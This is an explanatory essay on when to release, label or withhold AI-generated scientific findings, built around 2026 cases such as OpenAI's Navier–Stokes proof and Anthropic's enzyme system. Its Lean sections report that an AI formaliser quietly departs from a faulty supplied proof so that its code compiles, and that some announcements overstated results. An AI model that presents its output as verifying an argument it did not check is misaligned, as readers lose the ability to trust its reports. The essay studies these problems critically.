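# When to release, label or withhold high-impact findings made by AI

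## What is decided when an AI-generated finding is released

An AI-generated finding is a claim for which an AI system produced the main argument or the main evidence. It may be a proof, a candidate drug, a pattern in hospital data or a flaw in a widely used program. A release decision is the choice of what to disclose about such a finding, to whom, and when. Scientists have always made such choices, mostly by habit, sending out a paper once it was finished. This habit began to work less well in 2026, when AI companies started announcing results faster than specialists could read them.

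OpenAI made three different release decisions on 26 October 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it published a result about the behaviour of waves and left mathematicians to explain it. It also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that some computing problems have no fast solution, but asked a group of outside experts to explain the disproof. It announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, but left its release to a group of physicists, who at first held it back.

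A finding counts as AI-generated if AI did the main part of the work, which is a matter of degree. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes assistants, which search literature or analyse data under close human direction, from agentic systems, which plan and carry out a whole computational study. He places two kinds of system beyond these: self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments, and "AI Scientists", which also form and revise hypotheses. A finding is not AI-generated if the paper's author only used an assistant to tidy some code, but it is if an agentic system took the paper from idea to manuscript. The discoveries of Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, also count. Adam selected experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses, ran them, and used the results to revise the probability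 of each hypothesis.

### The claim, the evidence and the method

Suppose a laboratory uses an AI system to analyze the records of one group of hospitals. The system reports that patients who take a common blood-pressure drug with a common antibiotic suffer kidney failure twice as often as patients who take the blood-pressure drug alone. That statement is the claim. The evidence is whatever supports the claim, in this case the patient counts and the statistical analysis; in mathematics it would be a proof. The method is how the system reached the claim: the model, the prompts (the instructions people typed in), the computing it used and the failed attempts.

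Failed attempts can greatly affect how much a reader should trust a finding. Suppose the system tested 400 pairs of drugs before it reported this one. Medical researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If none of the 400 pairs had any effect, the system would still find about 400 × 0.05 = 20 "significant" results. A reader who sees only the alarming pair will trust it far too much.

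A proof is different, since a correct proof stays correct however many attempts came before it, but there is still a case for publishing the method. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the roughly 90-year-old question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a write-up of the proof and a version that a computer could check. The next day, a blogger at Columbia University's mathematics department complained in *A Modest Proposal* that such announcements did not explain how the company had obtained the result. The blogger argued that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe their methods, as experimental scientists must describe their set-up. Others could then adopt the technique, and it would be easier to settle who had an idea first.

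OpenAI only partly disclosed how it produced the results when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October. It gave an average figure for computing and said it had posed about 4,000 problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* noted that it did not give the prompts or the computing time for each problem, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) added that it had released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that until people could use the model and replicate the results, they should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one go as unverified. His doubt is about how the model produced the proofs, so even a correct proof would not settle it.

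Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, published a paper containing a proof by GPT-5, in which he marked every paragraph as human or AI writing and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* welcomed the openness but doubted that the practice would spread, because labelling takes time and the line between human and AI writing is blurred when a person writes the prompt, then selects and corrects the output.

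### How other people check a finding

A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before any journal has judged it. In peer review, a journal's editor sends the paper to a few specialists, who look for mistakes and advise whether to publish. Mathematicians can also formalise a proof by rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

If the Lean code passes, its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The computer cannot check whether these are the conclusion and assumptions that the paper's readers have in mind. Lean co-founder Leo de Moura told a meeting at Stanford that this check would remain a human activity (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). The computer also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. The drug claim has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to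 rerun the analysis and then look for the same effect in other hospitals.

Companies often announce results before any of this has happened. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) objects that press releases and blog posts bring publicity "on market timelines", often with no paper that anyone can evaluate. It says such announcements can support peer review but cannot replace it. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

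### The options

The laboratory with the drug finding has roughly five courses open to it:

- publish everything;
- publish with a verification status, a label saying which checks the claim has passed and which it has not;
- announce the claim but hold the evidence;
- share the finding privately with experts;
- hold everything.

| Option | Claim (the two drugs together double the risk) | Evidence (patient counts, analysis) | Method (model, prompts, computing, the other 399 pairs) |
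|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Public | Public | Public |
| Publish with a verification status | Public, with the label "second team reran the analysis; no test yet on other hospitals' records" | Public | Public, at least as far as the label depends on it |
| Announce the claim, hold the evidence | Public | Laboratory only | Laboratory only |
| Share privately with experts | Kidney specialists and the drug regulator | The same people | The same people, if they ask for it |
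| Hold everything | Laboratory only | Laboratory only | Laboratory only |

Announcing the claim alone seems the oddest choice here, because patients would hear that their pills might be dangerous and their doctors would have no way to check. Yet OpenAI did something close to this in September 2026, when it said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not say which problems or when it would publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

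A laboratory can also combine these options or move from one to another. It might send the drug finding to the regulator first and publish it with a label a month later. So any decision to withhold a finding should include how long to withhold it.

### Two ways to be wrong

The laboratory may release a false claim, or it may withhold a true one. Different people pay for each mistake.

Suppose the drug claim is false and the laboratory publishes it. Some patients stop taking a pill that was protecting them from a stroke. Specialists spend months refuting the claim, and meanwhile other researchers build on the mistake. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, gave the same warning about mathematics in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, saying that wrong drafts are easy to produce and that once they clutter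 the literature, their errors spread into later work. The laboratory's reputation also suffers, though usually later, after it has enjoyed the attention.

If the claim is true and the laboratory withholds it, patients go on taking both drugs, and some of them lose their kidneys. Rival researchers keep working on a question that already has an answer. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Terence Tao fears young mathematicians may lose years of work in the present rush of AI results. Publication can cause that loss, but secrecy makes it worse, because a doctoral student cannot drop a problem that she does not know a machine has solved. The laboratory itself may lose little beyond some credit, and perhaps it keeps a commercial advantage.

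Announcing a claim while withholding the evidence can cause both kinds of harm. Rivals may abandon the problem because of the announcement without having an argument to learn from. If the claim is wrong, outsiders cannot show that it is.

Releasing a false claim is also more likely to draw criticism than withholding a true one, because the patients whom a withheld finding would have helped do not know that it exists. A laboratory that learned only from complaints would therefore grow too cautious, although the wish for publicity is a strong incentive to release. In both cases, the people who decide are mostly not the people who are harmed by a mistake. Outside advice does not change that. For example, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who came together in September 2026 after an approach from OpenAI, takes no payment and has no decision-making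 power at any company.

### Two senses of "high impact"

A high-impact claim is one that would change what many people believe or do. Some of these claims are harmful if false, such as the drug warning and the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis, so a mistaken disproof would lead researchers to distrust sound results.

Other claims are dangerous if true. A working method for breaking into a hospital's computers does its harm precisely because it works.

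These two worries should be kept separate because checking has opposite effects on them. Further testing makes the drug claim safer to publish, but it makes the break-in method more useful to a burglar. A single claim can raise both worries. Suppose an AI system reports a fast way to factor the very large numbers that protect many online payments. If the report is false and banks believe it, they spend a fortune replacing sound systems. If it is true and public, thieves can use the method before banks replace their systems.

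### What is new compared with human research

Human researchers also make mistakes, keep secrets and hurry to be first, but a reader of a human proof could normally assume that somebody understood it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the long-standing norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An AI system can now produce an argument that the person who prompted it can neither follow nor check. At the Stanford meeting, Tao proposed a practical test of whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. Many correct AI proofs could fail this test for a while.

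Alper and colleagues hold that only the human authors are responsible for correctness, and they describe credit and responsibility as going together. OpenAI has said that it will seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, which leaves some doubt about who is responsible for mistakes in them.

Claims also arrive in batches. The October manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Specialists can need months or years to review a single major proof. A laboratory can hardly assess every claim separately, so it tends to apply one rule to all of them, and even a good rule lets errors through. If each of 372 claims had a 99% chance of being right, one would still expect three or four to be wrong, with no obvious sign of which. The mathematician Daniel Litt worried about this in Scientific American's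 *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, which warns that subtly wrong proofs could overwhelm the people who would have to check them.

Finally, the laboratory may hold the only copy of the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the system that wrote the October manuscripts, whereas biologists with the right equipment can repeat a colleague's experiment. AGMAI has asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models.

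Releasing a finding is separate from releasing the model that made it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI published the manuscripts without giving a release date for the model. Releasing a model gives everyone with access all of its capabilities, good and bad, while releasing a finding only puts one claim, or one batch of claims, in front of people who may act on it. A company can have excellent reasons to keep a model private but no good reason to withhold a proof. While the model stays private, however, outsiders can't test the company's account of how the model found the proof.

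## How evidence for an AI-generated finding can be mixed

Evidence for a finding is mixed when it supports the claim on some checks but fails or is missing on others. People often use one word for this, such as "verified" or "disputed", without saying which check they mean. Those words cover at least four separate questions. The earlier imaginary finding, that a common blood-pressure drug and a common antibiotic together double the risk of kidney failure, can illustrate them.

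- Is the argument correct? That is, does this particular proof, or this particular analysis of the data, establish its conclusion? The drug analysis would fail if a programming slip had counted some patients twice.
- Does the checked statement match the announced one? Suppose a second team confirmed a rise in abnormal blood tests, but the laboratory announced a rise in kidney failure. The check was sound, but it was a check of something else.
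- Is the result new, and does the announcement credit the people whose ideas it uses? A drug regulator may have warned about this pair years ago.
- Does the result mean what the announcement leads people to believe? If the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it has doubled, but many patients who read "doubles the risk" will imagine something much worse.

A finding can pass any one of these and fail another. A true theorem can also come with a faulty proof, so it matters which argument one is assessing. This distinction was central to a dispute over the most famous AI result of 2026.

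### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem, which lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under statements C and D, a flow can break down, and an outside force is allowed if it is smooth, with no jumps or kinks.

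On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches thin, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is that several terms in the equations must become enormous and still cancel almost exactly, so that the remaining force is smooth.

OpenAI had begun a week earlier, on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. It gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of AI agents (copies of a model that work on their own and send each other messages). It also set them easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler problem and found a breakdown. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other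 Clay problems, gave them the Euler result, and used its coding tool Codex to share each group's best ideas with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model that OpenAI sells to the public, needed another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at $6–10 million.

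Mathematicians soon came to believe the result, but they found the 166-page paper hard to read. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR. He also said that the Lean code compiled as expected and that there was a consensus among mathematicians that the proof was correct. So specialists were relying on the Lean code while they were still working through the written argument. That is reasonable only to the extent that the code is evidence for the theorem. Whether the code is also evidence for the written argument depends on how that argument relates to the code.

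### How a valid formal proof can certify something else

Formalising a result in Lean involves two translations, first of the definitions and theorem, then of the proof. The computer checks only that the Lean proof proves the Lean theorem, so either translation can misstate the English original without producing an error message.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI system that must translate the theorem "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into code but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true, so the code can still compile. Errors in definitions can be harder to see. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, counting zero as a whole number. There is no such n, since every number is itself plus zero. But Lean's standard command for the smallest member of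 a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI system can therefore translate the definition, prove a formula about the nonexistent n, and get code that compiles.

Careful people also make mistakes of this kind. The public repository *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contains formal versions of all seven Clay problems and records their defects. In its version of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, the definitions ensured that every such shape had no points. This made the conjecture true in the way that any statement about all the pupils in an empty classroom is true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, supplied a proof of this defect. An error in the version of P versus NP, a question about which computing problems have fast solutions, put every problem into the class NP. In the version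 of the Yang–Mills problem, a two-dimensional toy model satisfied the existence statement.

At one time the repository included a combined statement for the Navier–Stokes problem, "A or B or C or D", as if proving it would solve the problem. Proving it takes no knowledge of fluid dynamics. Either A is true or it has a counterexample, and a counterexample to A, after some rescaling, is an example of what C requires, with the outside force set to zero. A or C is therefore always true, and so is the combined statement, but the prize is for finding out which alternative holds. The maintainers removed the statement in June 2026 and again in September, after somebody reintroduced it in July.

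Even a sound formal statement involves choices. The repository imposes the fluid equations only after time zero, because the kind of derivative it uses is not defined at time zero itself. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate Lean version, includes time zero and uses a one-sided derivative there. To check whether a Lean theorem matches the official problem, a reader has to work through details like these.

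A large body of valid code can be worth very little if no person checks that it faithfully translates the original mathematics. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote responses from Lean users. Jack McCarthy examined one book, in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and judged that none of them was accurate. Brian Nugent found that the only algebraic geometry statements Meta's system had proved were those already in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI systems.

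This translation seems to have preserved the main theorem for Navier–Stokes. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, but they object to the translation of the proof.

### Two proofs of one theorem

An AI system that formalises a proof usually starts with a Lean version of the theorem and a proof in English. Using the English proof as a guide, it writes Lean code, then tests and revises the code in a loop until it compiles. The loop doesn't test whether the Lean proof still uses the same reasoning as the English one. If the English proof contains a mistake, the system has to depart from that proof to finish.

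Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to formalise a school-level proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof they supplied wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned valid Lean code with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A person who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the supplied proof was correct.

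They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found two places where these differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) and an operation N⁻¹ that undoes a derivative taken in one fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are:

- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
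- in the Lean code, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of five extra derivatives of F, while the paper's version requires only four.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. One can split F into waves, each with a frequency k. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits the wave with frequency k to a size of about 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Undoing the derivative can multiply this bound by 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by another m powers of 1 + |k|. That leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a series with a fourth power, so it needs one more derivative. Since both sums are finite, the mismatch is no reason to think the paper's lemma is false, but the Lean code does not prove that lemma.

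The other mismatch is more substantial. As part of showing that a solution is unique, the paper bounds the effect of pressure in terms of B, a local measure of how much two solutions differ in velocity. The bound in the Lean code also depends on A, which measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from it by simple substitution. The paper cites a known theorem at this step. The Lean proof instead uses a more elementary fact, perhaps because that was easier to establish in Lean.

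Bastounis and colleagues also showed that GPT-6 Astra Ultra, a version of the model OpenAI had used for the formalisation, described each of these discrepancies in about three minutes. Confirming them by hand took far longer. They suspect there are more discrepancies, and they expect to find similar problems in OpenAI's Euler proof, although they have only examined it preliminarily.

Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, and his colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. OpenAI is probably right, but in saying so it concedes the main point. If there are two proofs, the computer has checked only one of them, and people are trying to read the other.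 OpenAI's repository offers formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which is a fair description if "results" means the main theorem and not every lemma used to prove it.

This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether Navier–Stokes can break down. But mathematicians mostly want a proof like this for its techniques, and the computer check doesn't guarantee that Lemma 8.6 holds for anyone who wants to use it in other work. In fairness to OpenAI, people who formalise proofs by hand also change the argument where another route is easier. The problem is that readers may treat the code as verification of the paper's own argument.

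Bastounis and colleagues also make the more sweeping claim that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can always do). Specifically, they prove that no program can decide in every case whether a definition like that of the non-existent n refers to anything, even if the program is given a solution to the halting problem. This rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly and always gives an answer. People can still check one paper against one piece of code, though the work is slow and someone has to be willing to do it.

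### Is it new, and whose idea was it?

Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether the result is new or who deserves credit for it. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, including results on how densely spheres can fit together in many dimensions and whether every group (a basic structure in algebra) has a property called soficity. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at its ordinary prices. Its staff prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and attributed the mathematics to its system.

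Complaints about the citations came within days. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University wrote that he was deeply impressed by the sphere-packing result. But the second page described a technique, applying the Mellin transform to a certain family of functions, as the work's first new idea. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, pointed out that he and a collaborator had already used it prominently in a 2016 paper. OpenAI had not cited that paper, although it was the first result of a simple Google search. Miller suggested that either OpenAI was careless or the model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company could no longer trace where the model's ideas came from. If the second explanation is right, the problem will recur however careful the staff are, unless somebody searches the literature separately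 for each step. On 16 August Miller added that OpenAI had still not replied.

The soficity result drew a different complaint. Its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper, and he blamed the publicity instead. The original announcement said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the two earlier papers contradicted. OpenAI later changed the wording, and its page now describes each result as resolving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. The company told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates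 to the paper.

Neither complaint gives a reason to doubt the theorems. Miller and Fournier-Facio took the theorems to be correct and new, but objected to how OpenAI had described their origins. Miller used the word "misconduct", which implies intent, and an omitted reference cannot prove intent. The missing citation still does practical harm, because the 2016 paper is a good starting point for a reader who wants to understand the sphere-packing proof.

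In an earlier case, the AI's results had already been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. His site marks a problem as "open" when he personally knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Weil deleted the post.

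The solutions could all be correct, and finding them was useful. Terence Tao regards literature searches as one of the best present uses of AI in mathematics. An announcement that GPT-5 had located ten overlooked papers would have been true and interesting. But "found solutions" can mean either looking them up or working them out, and readers naturally took it in the second, more exciting sense.

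### The Buckmaster–Alpöge dispute

The argument over credit for Navier–Stokes is harder to settle because it concerns unpublished work. Part of it is undisputed. Over several years, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, developed a way to make fluid equations break down by adding an outside force. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the combined force was too rough for the Clay problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's proof follows a closely related strategy, and OpenAI's paper cites their work. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Fefferman called the pair the heroes of the story.

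Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year extending the same method with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but did this work in a private capacity. The two obtained a breakdown of the Euler equations under a smooth force on 15 August and had verified it in Lean a week later. They published late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers and said that outside pressure had forced them to hurry.

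He says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after it had heard of their progress. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and when he asked whether the new model had trained on those sessions, he got no answer. He also says that OpenAI proposed that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, and that he refused. He found the use of a smooth force suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying it. But he says that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is accusing nobody. Two weeks later he went somewhat further, telling NPR that OpenAI had known more about their work than it let on.

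OpenAI agrees that a rumour set off its effort. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It recognises that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first, and notes that its own Euler result is for the equations without a force. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reported that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whom Buckmaster named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he denied using the pair's prompt or proofs, although the article notes that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

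The agents could plausibly have reached that method innocently. The official problem includes the two statements that allow a force, and OpenAI says that it assigned separate groups of agents to them. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they may well have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. This makes independent discovery believable but does not prove it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that formalisation cannot settle where the ideas came from, because nobody outside the company can inspect how it trained the model. An outside auditor with access to the training data and the agents' messages might be able to settle this, but until then the theorem's origin stays in doubt even if the theorem is secure.

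### What the result means

The same outside force caused confusion about what OpenAI had shown. The problem's wording permits a smooth force in C and D, so a breakdown under such a force meets the terms of the prize. Fefferman, who wrote the problem, said he was thrilled to see it solved. The Next Web, however, treated it as an open question whether the result met the terms, and read OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt.

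But the official wording differs from what many specialists had in mind. Scientific American reported that most experts write the problem without the outside force, because they assumed it would make no difference. The version without the force (a failure of statements A or B) remains open, so OpenAI solved the Clay problem without showing that an undisturbed fluid can break down. Readers who have that version in mind will think OpenAI proved more than it did. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof calls for similar care. OpenAI says it has proved that the theory exists, but the prize problem also concerns a "mass gap".

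Engineers can keep using the Navier–Stokes equations to design aeroplanes, though newspaper readers may doubt this after Scientific American described the equations as "fatally flawed". Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, and Quanta says that results about singularities have no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI's announcement handled this point fairly well. It mentioned the smooth force and explained that the breakdown lies in how the equations model a fluid. Much of the misunderstanding arose when other people shortened the announcement.

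### When there is no proof checker

In biology, even checking whether a finding is correct takes time. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results of the company's new biology laboratory on 23 September 2026. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* describes how some 950 agents running on Anthropic's model Claude spent 21 hours searching through stored DNA sequences. They turned up over 200,000 genes that code for the same kind of enzyme, then picked out 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one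 for a protein whose role nobody knows.

The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified it. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise that the repeats and the extra protein belong to a larger system, which the company named ART. Anthropic published the work as a preprint. It does not know what ART does, but its initial experiments suggest that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is.

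On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism" with uses in gene therapy. He hedged this claim, and Anthropic's announcement said that the function was unknown. But a pattern in viral DNA is far from being a treatment, and diplomats are poorly placed to judge how far. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, kept closer to the evidence. In remarks that Anthropic released, he called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said they merited further investigation.

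Then Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, said that his group already knew about the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that Mestre had studied the system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, but had not yet published. He asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly by using his group's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

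These statements can all be true. Anthropic could be first to publish and Mestre first to know, so whether the result is new depends on whether "new" means newly published or newly known. Mestre's account also affects how confident one should be in the biology, as well as who gets credit. If his group found the same system independently, that is good evidence that the system is real. If Claude somehow drew on his group's notes, there is only one discovery, and counting it as two would overstate the evidence.

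Anthropic's claims need different experiments. To confirm that the pattern exists, another team could repeat the search on DNA from other sources and rule out sequencing errors. It should also count how often such repeats appear beside unrelated genes. A search through 200,000 genes has many opportunities to turn up a striking result by coincidence, as does a search through 400 pairs of drugs.

To show that the parts work together, biologists would put the system into bacteria and disable the repeats, the enzyme and the mystery protein one at a time. If removing the repeats changed nothing, the resemblance to CRISPR would be superficial. To show that ART is programmable, they would rewrite part of its sequence, predict which target it should now act on, and test the prediction. A claim that ART can edit genes would require evidence of precise changes in human cells with little damage elsewhere,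 and a claim about gene therapy would require much more. A second laboratory would then have to reproduce the results. Success at one stage leaves the next claim unproven, so anyone announcing a finding about ART should say which stage the evidence has reached.

The table sets the cases against the four questions.

| Case | Is the argument correct? | Does the checked statement match the announced one? | Is it new and properly credited? | Does it mean what the announcement says? |
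|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Probably: the solutions came from published papers | No formal check | No: other people had already solved the problems | No: "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution |
| Meta's textbooks, spring 2026 | Yes, in that the code compiled | No, according to Lean users who examined parts of it | Much of the algebraic geometry was already in Mathlib | No: the code did not translate the books |
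| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Yes, according to the Lean certificates | The critics raised no objection | New theorems, but with a missing citation | Partly: OpenAI withdrew the claim of a decade without progress |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Lean proof: yes. Written proof: not settled | Main theorem: yes. At least two intermediate estimates: no | New; Buckmaster questions whether his unpublished work played a part, and OpenAI denies it | Yes for the official problem; no for readers who imagine a fluid with no outside force |
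| Anthropic's enzyme system, September 2026 | Not settled: a preprint with early experiments | The pattern: yes. Gene editing: no test yet | First to publish, according to Anthropic; Mestre reports four years of earlier work | Yes for an unexplained system with CRISPR-like repeats; gene therapy is only a hope |

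## How much evidence to require before release

In most of these cases, at least one question was still open when the company announced its finding. A laboratory that waited to answer every question would publish very little, so it needs some idea of how likely a claim must be to be true before releasing it. According to decision theory, this depends on how harmful it would be to release a false claim compared with withholding a true one.

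### Release or withhold

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence so far. Let L be the loss from releasing the claim if it is false, and W the loss from withholding it if it is true. Suppose that releasing a true claim or withholding a false one causes no loss. This assumption is reasonable except for findings that could do harm if they are true.

If the laboratory releases the claim, the loss is L with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it withholds the claim, the expected loss is pW. Releasing is at least as good when (1 − p)L ≤ pW, which rearranges to

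p ≥ L/(L + W).

Suppose that, for the imaginary finding about the blood-pressure drug and the antibiotic, a false alarm would do 10 units of harm and silence about a real danger would do 5. The laboratory should publish if p is at least 10/15, or about 0.67. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would be about 0.33, and the laboratory might have to publish a warning that was probably false. People act on similar reasoning when they leave a building because the fire alarm rings, although most fire alarms are false.

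Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Here, L is the harm of treating a healthy person and W is the benefit of treating a sick one.

Suppose the drugs are ten times as popular, so that both mistakes do ten times as much harm. The threshold becomes 100/150, which is still 0.67, because the factor of ten cancels. Only the ratio of L to W matters. If a claim is high-impact only because both mistakes are proportionally worse, then under this formula it needs no more evidence than a trivial claim. Some people will conclude that the formula is missing something, and others doubt that stakes should affect the standard of evidence at all. The formula does omit the other options a laboratory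 usually has besides releasing or withholding.

### Adding expert review

Suppose the laboratory can also have experts check the claim, at a cost c. Assume for now that they always reach the right answer, although real reviewers do not. The laboratory will then release the claim if it is true and withhold it if it is false, so it loses only c, whatever p was. The three expected losses are:

- release: (1 − p)L
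- withhold: pW
- review: c

Releasing is at least as good as review when (1 − p)L ≤ c, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c/L. Withholding is at least as good as review when pW ≤ c, that is, when p ≤ c/W. Between those two values, the laboratory should send the claim to the experts.

With L = 10, W = 5 and c = 1, it should release a claim if p is 0.90 or above, withhold it if p is 0.20 or below, and review it otherwise. A claim with p = 0.75 passed the earlier threshold of 0.67 but now goes to review, because releasing it has an expected loss of 2.5 and checking it has a loss of 1.

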